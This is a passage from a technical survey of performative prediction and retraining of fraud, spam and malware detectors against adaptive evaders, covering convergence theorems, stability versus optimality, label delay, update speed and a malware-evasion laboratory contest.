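The main theorem uses three constants:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the data respond. If two detectors differ by a distance $d$, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$ in earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that items have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as $\theta$ changes.
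- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when an item or the detector changes.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable detector, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

To see why, take two detectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and let $G(\theta)$ and $G(\theta')$ be the detectors that retraining produces from their data. On the data from $\theta'$, the average loss is flat at $G(\theta')$, because that is its minimum. Now replace those data with the data from $\theta$. The two distributions are at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ apart, so the slope at $G(\theta')$ is now at most $\beta\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$. A loss with strong convexity $\gamma$ and slope $s$ at some point has its minimum within $s/\gamma$ of that point. Hence

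$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each retraining multiplies the distance between any two detectors by at most that ratio. The Banach fixed-point theorem then implies that retraining leaves exactly one detector unchanged. The argument assumes enough data to know $D(\theta_t)$ exactly. In the finite-sample version, the number of items needed per round grows exponentially with the number of features.

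A detector with one setting shows what happens on either side of the limit. Suppose $\theta$ is the detector's estimate of the typical fraudulent payment, in hundreds of dollars. Fraudsters steal \$300 at a time when $\theta = 0$, and \$100$\varepsilon$ less for each unit that $\theta$ rises, so each fraudulent payment is $z = 3-\varepsilon\theta$ hundred dollars. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are 1, and retraining changes the setting from $\theta$ to $3-\varepsilon\theta$.

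| Retrainings | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.72 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0 | −1.46 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 3 | 4.76 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the setting converges to 2, with $\varepsilon = 1$ it alternates between 0 and 3 forever, and with $\varepsilon = 1.2$ it diverges. Payments can't be negative, so the third case would also end up alternating between 0 and 3. All three cases have a stable setting at $3/(1+\varepsilon)$, but retraining jumps past it every time in the last two.

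Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail however weakly the data respond. In their example, the loss is $\beta z\theta$, the setting $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1, and the data $z$ equal $\varepsilon\theta$. A linear loss has its minimum at one end of the range, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The evasion rate in the two-trait game is also linear in the probability of checking A, so the theorem doesn't cover that game.

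They also simulated a lender who retrains a credit model on 18,357 real loan records. Applicants could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, and shifted each one by $\varepsilon$ times its weight in the model. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small $\varepsilon$ and diverged for large $\varepsilon$. In a version with two features, both changeable, the models oscillated for large $\varepsilon$.

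Only the smallest $\varepsilon$ in the main experiment, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. When the lender took a single gradient step per round instead of retraining fully, no value of $\varepsilon$ met the corresponding condition. The models still converged for small values, so the conditions are evidently stricter than necessary. The simulation used a fixed formula for how applicants responded, so it tests the theory and not how real applicants behave.

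### Stable but not optimal

In the payment example, the stable setting happens to be optimal too, because the estimate is exactly right there, but stable settings aren't always optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their example also applies to detection if the response is in the opposite direction. Suppose a detector estimates that an item is malicious with probability $\tfrac12+\theta$ if it has a certain trait and $\tfrac12-\theta$ if it doesn't. The true probabilities are $\tfrac12 \pm (0.3-0.5\theta)$, because the trait becomes less informative as the detector relies on it more.

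Retraining changes $\theta$ to $0.3-0.5\theta$, which settles at 0.2, while the optimal value is 0.15. Retraining fits the detector as if the trait will stay equally informative, whereas a defender who anticipates the evaders' response relies on the trait a little less to keep it informative. The difference is small here, since the average squared error is 0.210 at the stable point and 0.205 at the optimum, compared with 0.25 for a detector that ignores the trait.

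In general, the distance between a stable detector and an optimal one is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the item. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that this bound can be too large to mean anything. Their example has the loss $-\beta\theta z+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$ and data at $z = \varepsilon\theta$, which gives a performative risk of

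$$\left(\tfrac{\gamma}{2}-\varepsilon\beta\right)\theta^2.$$

Zero is the only stable point. If $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to zero, but the bracketed term is negative, so zero has the highest risk of any point.

With $\gamma = \beta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.75$ and settings between −1 and 1, a defender who starts at 1 has a loss of −0.25, the lowest possible once the data have responded to the detector. Retraining moves the setting to 0.75, which lowers the loss on the recorded data to −0.28, but the loss rises to −0.14 once the data respond to the new detector. Each further retraining also lowers the loss on the recorded data and raises it after deployment, so the deployed loss approaches zero.

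The data in this example move towards the detector, as when people watch more of the videos that a site recommends. If they moved away from it, with $z = -\varepsilon\theta$, the stable point would be the best one. The example proves that stability guarantees nothing about quality, but it is a poor model of malware or fraud, because evaders mostly move away from what a detector looks for.

Retraining alone is not enough to find the optimum. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex if $\varepsilon \le \gamma/2\beta$ and the data provoked by a detector between two others are no harder to classify than a mixture of the data provoked by those two. A defender can then search for the optimum by deploying variations, or by estimating $D$ from such trials and optimising against the estimate. Both methods require experimenting on live evaders. Kehrenberg and colleagues note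 that an optimum is also hard to verify. A defender can check that a detector is stable by retraining once, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how evaders would respond to every alternative.

### Raising the limit

In one dimension, a defender who knows how the data respond can find the stable setting with simple algebra, even when retraining diverges. With many parameters, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that computing even an approximately stable detector is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. The problem becomes this hard as soon as $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is slightly above 1, even with squared loss and a linear response like the one in the payment example. This is a worst-case result, and several methods converge beyond this limit in particular cases.

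The simplest approach is to add a penalty for large settings. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses retraining rules of the same form as $3-\varepsilon\theta$. A penalty of strength $\delta$ divides each new setting by $1+\delta$, so retraining converges exactly when $\varepsilon < 1+\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the setting converges to 1.11 instead of the true stable value of 1.36. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a heavy penalty can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

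Hardt also shows how to find the stable point from just two retrainings. In the diverging column of the table, the setting first rises by 3 and then falls by 3.6. The ratio of the two changes gives $\varepsilon = 1.2$, so the stable setting is $3/2.2$, or 1.36. This works only if the response is exactly linear and stays the same from round to round. Another of Hardt's theorems handles arbitrarily strong responses by rescaling the model after every round, but only when the data follow the model, so it doesn't apply to evaders who move away.

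Older data can also stabilise retraining. If the defender fits each detector to the last two rounds together, the payment example becomes $\theta_{t+1} = 3-\varepsilon(\theta_t+\theta_{t-1})/2$, which converges for every $\varepsilon$ below 2. With data from all rounds, it converges for any positive $\varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon = 1.2$ the first five settings are 0, 3, 1.20, 1.32 and 1.34. Cumulative retraining didn't help in the two-trait game against evaders who respond to the current detector, because that detector had to check either A or B, whereas the payment detector can settle on an intermediate value.

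Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove a more modest gain for a broad class of problems. They measure the response by $\chi^2$ divergence, which compares how common each item is under two detectors, so their convergence condition uses a different ratio from $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Ordinary retraining converges if this ratio is below 1, and averaging the last two rounds raises the limit to $2/\sqrt3$, about 1.155. The theorem doesn't cover evaders who invent a new disguise, because the $\chi^2$ divergence is infinite if a disguise appears under one detector and never under the other.

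Under the original assumptions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ in the worst case. They also prove that no weighting of past rounds can guarantee a factor smaller than half of that. In their credit-scoring simulation, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment. Using more rounds helped further, but by less and less.

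### When part of the data ignores the detector

Some of the items that a detector sees don't depend on it at all. Many benign senders have never heard of it, and some malware authors have other targets in mind. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data in round $t$ as a mixture,

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the part that doesn't respond. It may drift over time for reasons of its own. The condition for convergence relaxes to $\varepsilon < \gamma/((1-\alpha)\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest share that $P_t$ ever has. If a quarter of the data in the payment example ignores the detector, $\varepsilon = 1.2$ is no longer too large, because the effective response is only 0.9.

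When $P_t$ drifts, the stable detector moves with it and retraining has to chase it. Lee and Zrnic bound the total excess loss, compared with deploying each round's stable detector, by a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable detector moves. For a constant share $\alpha$, each move is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{\gamma-(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\beta}$$

times the drift in $P_t$. In the payment example with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 1.2$, this factor is 2.5. The actual figure is only 0.13, because the bound has to allow for data that follow the detector and amplify its movements, whereas fraudsters who move away dampen them.

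A large unresponsive share can therefore help or hurt. In a credit-scoring simulation, Lee and Zrnic varied how quickly that share declined. Retraining did best with a rapid decline when $P_t$ jumped about at random, but with a share that remained large when $P_t$ stayed fixed.

### Evaders who all move at once

All the convergence conditions so far assume that a small change in the detector causes only a small change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where this fails. The model has a single setting between 0 and 1, and the data equal 1 when the setting is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining with squared loss makes the setting alternate between 0 and 1, and no setting is stable. The best-responding evader in the two-trait game switches disguises just as abruptly.

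Real evaders may be less precise. Suppose each has a slightly wrong idea of the setting, so their switching points are spread evenly over an interval of width $w$ around one half. The sensitivity is then finite, at $1/w$, but retraining with squared loss requires it to be below 1, so the interval would have to be wider than the whole range of settings. With $w = 0.2$ and a start at 0.49, the settings are 0.55, 0.25, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The imprecision delays the full cycle by only a few rounds.

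Evaders who change just enough to pass a threshold cause a different problem. A small change in the threshold moves most of them only slightly, but Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that if all senders are fully informed and maximise their gain, the data have a spike at the threshold and a gap just below it. They also prove that no stable detector exists if any random share of senders doesn't adapt.

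To see why, suppose that items above the threshold pass, and that before anyone adapts, higher-scoring items are more likely to be benign. If the spike is mostly malicious, retraining moves the threshold just above it. If the spike is mostly benign, retraining lowers the threshold, because the items just below it, whose senders didn't adapt, are even more likely to be benign than the spike, which also contains items that started with lower scores.

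Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that such spikes are often missing in practice. American credit scores showed no spike at 620, a common cutoff for cheaper loans, and restaurant ratings on Yelp showed none at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. Scores on New York school exams did spike at the pass marks while teachers could adjust their own students' scores, but the spikes disappeared after a grading reform. The researchers therefore propose a model in which each sender responds to a slightly wrong version of the detector, which smooths the data and restores stable points.

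The teachers are probably the better comparison for security. They knew the cutoff exactly and could put a score just above it, much like a malware author who tests each file against the detector before releasing it. Even smooth responses may be too strong for the theorems to apply. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo call the required limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice". They also study how many deployments it takes to stabilise the loop, which is related to update speed, the subject of the next section.

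### Stable mixtures of detectors

Randomising removes the need for any assumption about $D$. A mixture of detectors is stable if no single detector has a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that a defender can obtain such a mixture from any deterministic no-regret algorithm. After $T$ rounds, the defender draws one of the $T$ deployed detectors uniformly at random. In expectation, no single detector beats this mixture by more than the algorithm's external regret divided by $T$.

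The proof starts from the mixture's loss, which is the average, over all rounds, of each detector's expected loss on its own data. The recorded losses differ from these expected losses only by sampling noise that averages to zero, because each round's items are a fresh draw from $D(\theta_t)$. The regret bound limits how much better any fixed detector could have done on the recorded items. Regret bounds of this kind hold against adaptive adversaries, so the argument holds however abruptly $D(\theta)$ changes with $\theta$.

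With a strongly convex loss, cumulative retraining is itself such an algorithm. If the slope of the loss never exceeds $G$, its mixture is stable to within

$$\frac{G^2}{2\gamma}\cdot\frac{\ln T+1}{T}.$$

In the payment example with $\varepsilon = 1$ and settings between 0 and 3, this is 0.085 after a year of daily rounds and 1.3 after a year of monthly rounds, while the loss can't exceed 4.5. When the loss is convex but not strongly convex, gradient steps still give a stable mixture, but at the slower rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

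Cumulative retraining also makes the settings converge in the example with the jump at one half. Starting from 0, they are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half, which is also the optimal setting. But the data keep jumping between 0 and 1, so the detector's squared error stays close to one quarter.

The theorem doesn't help a defender who deploys check A on some days and check B on others while evaders see which is in use. No deterministic rule for choosing between two fixed checks has low regret, so the defender has to deploy detectors that pick a check at random for each item and let the algorithm adjust the odds of each check.

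Stability of a mixture is the same thing as external regret, so a mixture can be stable and still catch nothing. Farina and Perdomo also extend the theorem to data that depend on the whole history of deployments, which covers evaders who remember every earlier detector. The guarantee then applies only to the sequence of detectors that the defender has already deployed. If the defender later draws from those detectors at random, the evaders may respond differently than they did the first time.

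## Update speed and delay in the proofs

The theory in the previous section assumes that evaders respond as soon as a new detector goes live and that the defender has labelled data before retraining. In practice both take time. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how these times combine. Suppose that someone labels a new evasion after $L$ days. If the defender retrains every $P$ days, the next retraining comes $P/2$ days later on average, and the evasion works until then. The evader then needs $A$ days to find another one. The share of time in which the evader gets through is

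$$\frac{L+P/2}{L+P/2+A}.$$

| Label delay $L$ | Retraining interval $P$ | Time to a new evasion $A$ | Share of time evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 3 days | 78% |
| 7 days | 1 day | 3 days | 71% |
| 1 day | 7 days | 3 days | 60% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 3 days | 33% |

Retraining daily instead of weekly makes little difference here because labelling takes most of the time. With a week's label delay, no retraining schedule can bring the share below 70 per cent. Cutting a day from the label delay shortens an evasion's life by a full day, while cutting a day from the retraining interval shortens it by half a day. Slowing the evader down also helps. If $A$ rises to 10 days, the share in the first row falls to 51 per cent. Some operators delay their verdicts to try to slow evaders down.

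The model fails if evaders hold variants in reserve. $A$ is then zero, and they always get through whatever $L$ and $P$ are, like the evader in the two-trait game who already has both disguises. The model is too pessimistic if a retrained detector also blocks variants that nobody has tried yet.

It also ignores the evader's costs. Suppose making a new variant costs as much as the evader earns from five days of evasion. Making one is worthwhile in the first two rows, where a variant lasts 10.5 and 7.5 days respectively, but not in the third, where it lasts 4.5 days. The defender's speed can therefore affect which attacks are worth making.

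### The faster side follows

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that relative update speed decides which side leads in a Stackelberg game. Their example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, it leads, and spammers do best to write emails that beat that filter. But if the defender retrains every couple of hours and spammers rework their emails once a week, most of those emails will meet a filter that has already adapted to them. The spammers then become the leader and do best to choose emails that even the retrained filter handles badly.

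In the model, the slower side updates once per epoch and the faster side then updates $\tau$ times. Evaders adapt at a fixed pace, and the defender chooses whether to update faster or slower than they do. Each choice has its own convergence theorem.

A slow defender can reach the best commitment by experimenting. In each epoch, it makes a small random change to its current detector, deploys the result, waits for evaders to adapt, and measures the loss. It then moves the detector in the opposite direction from the change, with a larger step if the loss was high. Over many epochs, these steps reduce the loss on average. The theorem requires that the loss after evaders respond is a convex function of the detector and doesn't change too abruptly, and that the evaders' regret within an epoch vanishes as $\tau$ grows. The average excess loss over $T$ epochs then shrinks as $\sqrt d\,T^{-1/4}$,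 where $d$ is the number of parameters. Even with one parameter and a constant of 1, reducing the excess to 0.1 takes 10,000 epochs, or more than 800 years at one epoch a month.

Epochs don't have to keep getting longer if evaders take gradient steps on a loss with enough curvature and start each epoch from where they ended the last one. If they started afresh each time, the extra regret would grow in proportion to $T$.

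A fast defender only has to keep refitting the detector to the current attacks (latest-only retraining). That method failed badly against evaders who respond to every new detector, but here the defender updates many times for each move by the evaders. The theorem assumes that the defender gets arbitrarily close to its best response before the evaders move again. It also assumes that the evaders' regret vanishes once they take the defender's reaction into account, and that small changes in their observations change their behaviour only slightly. Both sides' average losses then approach those of the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the evaders lead, though the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

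Both theorems assume that each side always has a single best response, which isn't true in the two-trait game when the other side splits evenly. The second theorem also needs labels to arrive promptly. In the timing model with $L = 7$ and $A = 3$, evaders are faster than the defender no matter how often it retrains.

### Which order is better

In a zero-sum game the defender never loses by following. If $f(\theta,\mu)$ is the evasion rate of detector $\theta$ against attacks $\mu$, then

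$$\max_\mu \min_\theta f(\theta,\mu) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_\mu f(\theta,\mu).$$

The left side is the value when the evaders commit first and the defender responds, and the right side is the value when the order is reversed. In the two-trait game with fixed choices, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so whichever player adapts faster wins outright.

The order of moves does not matter when the game has a saddle point (in a zero-sum game, the same as a Nash equilibrium), because each side can then secure the value of the game even when it moves first. The two-trait game has a saddle point once both sides can randomise. Speed is therefore most valuable to a defender who can run only one check at a time, in full view of evaders, and much less valuable to one who draws a secret check for each item.

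In general-sum games, both sides can be better off if the evaders lead. Zrnic and colleagues show this first for linear regression. Suppose an outcome equals a feature plus noise, and every evader can raise the feature by up to $B$ to get a higher predicted score. If all of them raise it by $\mu$, the best-fitting line through the origin has slope $1/(1+\mu^2)$, so the shift adds $\mu/(1+\mu^2)$ to their scores. This gain is largest at $\mu = 1$. Beyond that, the defender relies on the feature so much less that raising it further lowers the evaders' scores.

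With $B = 3$, senders who lead stop at 1. They gain 0.5, and the defender's avoidable loss is 0.25. If the defender leads, the slope is already fixed when senders choose, so they all go to 3. The defender anticipates this and sets a slope of only 0.1, so senders gain 0.3 and the defender's loss is 0.45. The example depends on the line passing through the origin, because a defender who could subtract a constant would cancel a shift that everyone makes.

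The second case is closer to detection. The defender uses logistic regression, and only malicious senders alter their items. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side is worse off when the evaders lead. In simulations, they placed the two classes four units apart and let evaders move by up to two. When 10 or 50 per cent of items were benign, both sides did strictly better with the evaders leading. When 90 per cent were benign, or when evaders could move by only one unit, both orders of play gave the same equilibrium. Most items that real detectors process are benign, so the order may matter little in practice.

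A second set of simulations replaced the limit on movement with a penalty for it and gave similar results. All these runs lasted 50,000 epochs, or about 960 years at one epoch a week.

The benefit also requires evaders to hold back together. The model treats them as one player, but a spammer who competes with thousands of others has every reason to exaggerate as much as possible while the rest show restraint. Zrnic and colleagues give an example of coordination in another setting, where ride-hailing drivers logged off together until the pricing algorithm raised fares, then logged back on. They also point out that if evaders can choose their own pace and both sides want to lead, each may keep slowing down to let the other move more often.

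### What late labels do to regret

The regret bounds for a single defender assumed that each round's losses are known before the next round. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, credit Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich with the first analysis of delayed losses, in 2002. For a fixed delay of $D$ rounds, Weinberger and Ordentlich run $D+1$ separate copies of an ordinary algorithm in rotation. Each copy receives the losses from its last turn before its next turn, so it can run as if there were no delay.

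Each copy plays about $T/(D+1)$ rounds. With exponential weights and $N$ candidates, the total regret is at most about

$$(D+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{2(D+1)}\ln N} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{(D+1)\,T}{2}\ln N}.$$

A delay of $D$ rounds therefore multiplies the original bound by $\sqrt{D+1}$. With ten candidates and daily rounds for a year, the excess over the best single candidate is guaranteed to be at most 5.6 percentage points without delay. This limit rises to 15.9 points when labels arrive a week late and to 31 points when they arrive 30 days late. The 31-point limit is the same as for monthly rounds with no delay, since each of the 31 copies is used in only about 12 rounds. Delay does less harm when attacks are drawn from a fixed distribution and nobody is adapting. For that case, Joulani and colleagues report a result in which the delay adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it.

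Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* that when delays vary, as they do in practice, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{T+d_{\text{tot}}}$, where $d_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of all the delays. A few very late labels therefore do little harm if most arrive promptly. Rotating copies can't quite reach this rate, however the defender assigns rounds to them, so Esposito and colleagues designed a single algorithm that reaches it without knowing the delays in advance.

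The same formula applies to a defender who gets labels steadily but uses them only at the next retraining. With daily rounds, the average delay is about $L+P/2$ days, as in the timing model. Weekly retraining with a week's label delay makes the worst-case regret about 3.3 times as large as with instant feedback. Retraining daily reduces this factor to 2.8, while cutting the label delay to one day and still retraining weekly reduces it to 2.2. These results concern external regret, not policy regret. They also assume that all the feedback from a round arrives at once, but a defender usually gets labels item by item.

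### Deploying after every item or in batches

Even with instant labels, a defender has to decide how much data to collect before deploying an updated detector. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules in the previous section's setting, where the data depend on the deployed detector. Greedy deployment takes one gradient step after each item and deploys the result. Lazy deployment takes many steps on items collected under one detector before deploying the next.

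Both schedules converge to the stable detector under the same condition as full retraining, $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond, $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature and $\beta$ is its smoothness. Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance from the stable detector shrinks as $1/k$ after $k$ deployments, with a constant that grows as $\gamma-\varepsilon\beta$ approaches zero. Under lazy deployment, the defender collects a number of items proportional to $k^\alpha$ before the next deployment, for a chosen $\alpha$, and the squared distance shrinks at a rate close to $k^{-\alpha}$.

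This lets a defender use more items to reduce the number of deployments. If all constants are 1, the greedy schedule takes 10,000 items and 10,000 deployments to reach a squared distance of 0.0001. The lazy schedule with $\alpha = 2$ takes about 100 deployments but on the order of a million items. A defender who has plenty of data and must test every release would usually prefer the lazy schedule.

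In simulations, greedy deployment did better when the data responded weakly to the deployed model, and lazy deployment did better when the response was strong. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also ran the credit-scoring simulator described earlier, with a response so strong that no theorem applied. They gave both schedules the same initial step size because the theory's formula for greedy step sizes no longer gave a meaningful value. Lazy deployment converged much faster, and larger batches helped further.

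Large batches are not an advantage against every kind of evader, because lazy deployment with large batches is nearly the same as full retraining. In the payment example, where fraudsters move away from the detector's setting, full retraining diverged at $\varepsilon = 1.2$. A defender who moves only halfway towards each newly fitted setting gets 0, 1.5, 1.35, 1.365 and so on, which converges to the stable value of 1.36. Small, frequent updates are more stable here because the evaders move in the opposite direction to the detector, which limits how far the detector has to go. The factor $\gamma-\varepsilon\beta$ describes the opposite case, in which the data follow the detector.

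Shrinking step sizes are less attractive when the data drifts. Lee and Zrnic analyse greedy deployment when part of the data changes independently of the detector. With step sizes that shrink as $1/t$, they get sublinear regret if the stable detector's movement per round shrinks faster than $1/t$. If attacks keep changing at a steady pace, this condition fails, and a detector whose steps keep shrinking eventually falls behind.

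### Delay when both sides learn

Delay also affects whether two learning players converge. Optimistic updates, which are calculated as if the opponent's latest change will repeat, turned the outward spiral of the two-trait game into an inward one. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025) prove in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* that a one-round delay is enough to undo this.

They study a version of the optimistic update with two parameters: the delay $m$, in rounds, and a weight $n$ on the latest observed change. For the detector in the game $\min_x\max_y xy$, this is

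$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\big[\,y_{t-m} + n\,(y_{t-m}-y_{t-m-1})\,\big],$$

and the evader's update is the same with a plus sign and the roles reversed. With $m = 0$, setting $n = 0$ gives plain gradient steps and $n = 1$ gives the ordinary optimistic method.

For small steps, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of about $e^{(m-n+1/2)\eta^2}$ per round. This follows from the way the two sides circle each other. Data that are $m$ rounds old miss the evader's last $m$ changes, while the weight $n$ adds the latest known change $n$ times, so the detector in effect reacts to $y_t+(n-m)(y_{t+1}-y_t)$. The evader's change per round is about $\eta x_t$. Substituting this gives

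$$x_{t+1} \approx x_t - \eta y_t - (n-m)\,\eta^2 x_t.$$

The last term moves the detector towards equilibrium if $n > m$ and away from it if $n < m$. The extra half in the exponent comes from the outward drift of plain simultaneous steps.

| Delay $m$ | Weight $n$ | $m-n+\tfrac12$ | Change in distance per round with $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $+\tfrac12$ | grows by 0.5% |
| 0 | 1 | $-\tfrac12$ | shrinks by 0.5% |
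| 1 | 0 | $+\tfrac32$ | grows by 1.4% |
| 1 | 1 | $+\tfrac12$ | grows by 0.5% |
| 1 | 2 | $-\tfrac12$ | shrinks by 0.5% |

With one round of delay, the ordinary optimistic method therefore does no better than plain steps without delay. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that the two sides' total regret then grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$, whereas it stays bounded without the delay. Both proofs leave out the limits on probabilities, but simulations that included them gave similar results. In a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors with a delay of four rounds, play moved away from equilibrium with weights of 3 and 4 and converged with weights of 5 and 6.

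Setting $n = m+1$ restores convergence in zero-sum games if the steps are small enough. Suppose the latest labelled data are one round old, and the share of attacks disguising A has risen in them from 50 to 60 per cent. With $n = 2$, the defender trains as if the share were already 80 per cent. With a delay of seven rounds and $n = 8$, the same rise would give 140 per cent, which is impossible. Extrapolating that far makes sense only if the shares change very little from round to round, so both sides have to take small steps.

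The guarantee for total regret requires dividing the step size by $(m+1)(m+2)/2$, where $m$ is the delay in rounds, and the regret bound grows by the same factor. The factor is 3 for a delay of one round, 36 for seven and 496 for thirty. If labels take a week to arrive, weekly updates have a delay of one round and daily updates have a delay of seven. Switching from weekly to daily updates gives seven times as many steps, but each must be 12 times smaller, so the detector may move less in a week than before. Larger steps might work in practice because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the theorem shows no benefit from updating faster than labels arrive.

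Predicting even further ahead can speed up convergence. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026) studies the same update without limits on the strategies. With a weight of $m+1$, the guaranteed time to get within a given distance of equilibrium grows as $m^5$, so doubling a long delay multiplies the time by about 32. Raising the weight to $\tfrac32m+1$ reduces the growth to $m^2\log m$, so the same doubling multiplies the time by slightly more than four. The larger weight pulls play inwards more strongly and allows larger steps.

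A penalty for moving away from the middle can also counter delay. In the two-trait game, a penalty of strength $\tau$ pulls play inwards by about $\eta\tau$ per round, while the delay and the separate steps push it outwards by about $(m+\tfrac12)\eta^2$. The pull is stronger if $\eta$ is below roughly $\tau/(m+\tfrac12)$, so a longer delay again requires smaller steps. *Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multiagent Games* proves a result of this kind for exponential weights with optimism and an entropy penalty. Under random delays, play still converges exponentially fast, but noticeably more slowly because fewer learning rates work.

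Rotating copies also works when both sides learn. In *Optimal Learning in Games under Delayed Feedback*, Zhuang, Tsuchiya and Ito (2026) let both players run $D+1$ copies of an optimistic algorithm. Esposito and colleagues report that this keeps each player's regret to order $D+1$, up to logarithmic factors, rather than the square of the delay, and that no method can do better in general. Both players must know the delay and follow the same rotation. Esposito and colleagues' own algorithm requires neither. If both players use it, the duality gap of their averages shrinks in proportion to the largest number of rounds awaiting feedback at any one time, divided by $T$.

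### When only the defender has to wait

All these fast-convergence results assume that both players follow the prescribed rule, and most also assume that the players have the same delay. Evaders often learn within minutes whether an item got through, while the defender may wait weeks for labels. Esposito and colleagues extend their theorem to unequal delays, but only if the players keep telling each other which rounds' feedback has arrived. Each player then waits to use its own feedback until the other has received feedback for the same rounds. An evader has no reason to cooperate this way, and without cooperation the defender has only the slower guarantee of order $\sqrt{T+d_{\text{tot}}}$.

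In the two-trait game, a defender can make up for its own delay if the evader is predictable enough. Suppose the evader has no delay and takes plain gradient steps, while the detector's data are $m$ rounds old. The same small-step calculation gives a growth rate of $\tfrac12(m-n+1)\eta^2$, so the detector needs a weight $n$ of at least $m+2$ to converge. With one round of delay, $n = 3$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about half a per cent per round, as it would if both sides were optimistic and neither had a delay. This relies on the evader changing its mix of disguises gradually, because an evader who switches entirely to a new disguise at once gives the detector no trend to extrapolate.

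## Laboratory contests between retrained detectors and automated evaders

Most experiments with adaptive malware use a fixed detector, as *Whetstones* (2026) points out, so they can't show what happens when the defence adapts too. The malware contest of Jurečková and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its stopping rule, is one of the few in which both sides adapt over several rounds. For each of three malware families, they drew 250 malicious and 250 benign files and set some aside for testing. Each family had its own detector, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees).

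The evader was an automated tool with a fixed list of changes it could make to malware without breaking it. It learned by trial and error which changes got a file past the current detector. After each cumulative retraining of the detector, the tool went back to the original malware and tried to evade the detector again.

| Family | Evasion rate before retraining | After one retraining | Final detector | New evasions in each round |
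|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |

Retraining once stopped nearly all evasion by Mokes malware but had almost no effect on DCRat. A few more rounds ended nearly all evasion in every family. An experimenter who stopped after two rounds would have reported that retraining doesn't work against DCRat. The final detectors were also at least 98 per cent accurate on unaltered files.

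The Mokes figures are hard to reconcile. The once-retrained detector missed only 3 of 48 altered test files. Yet the first two rounds of the contest produced 130 and 139 new evasions from at most 202 malicious training files, and in one of those rounds the tool attacked a once-retrained detector. Either the two experiments differed in some detail or the results vary a lot between training runs. It is hard to tell which, because the published tables give one figure per family, with no spread across runs.

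### Was it an equilibrium?

Jurečková and colleagues conclude that all three contests reached an approximate Nash equilibrium, and that the evader had nothing left to gain against the final Mokes and DCRat detectors. Their conclusion is reasonable for the defender, because no other detector could beat a perfect score on these files. For the evader, it would require that no working alteration of the malware evades detection, but the experiment shows only that one tool found none within its limits.

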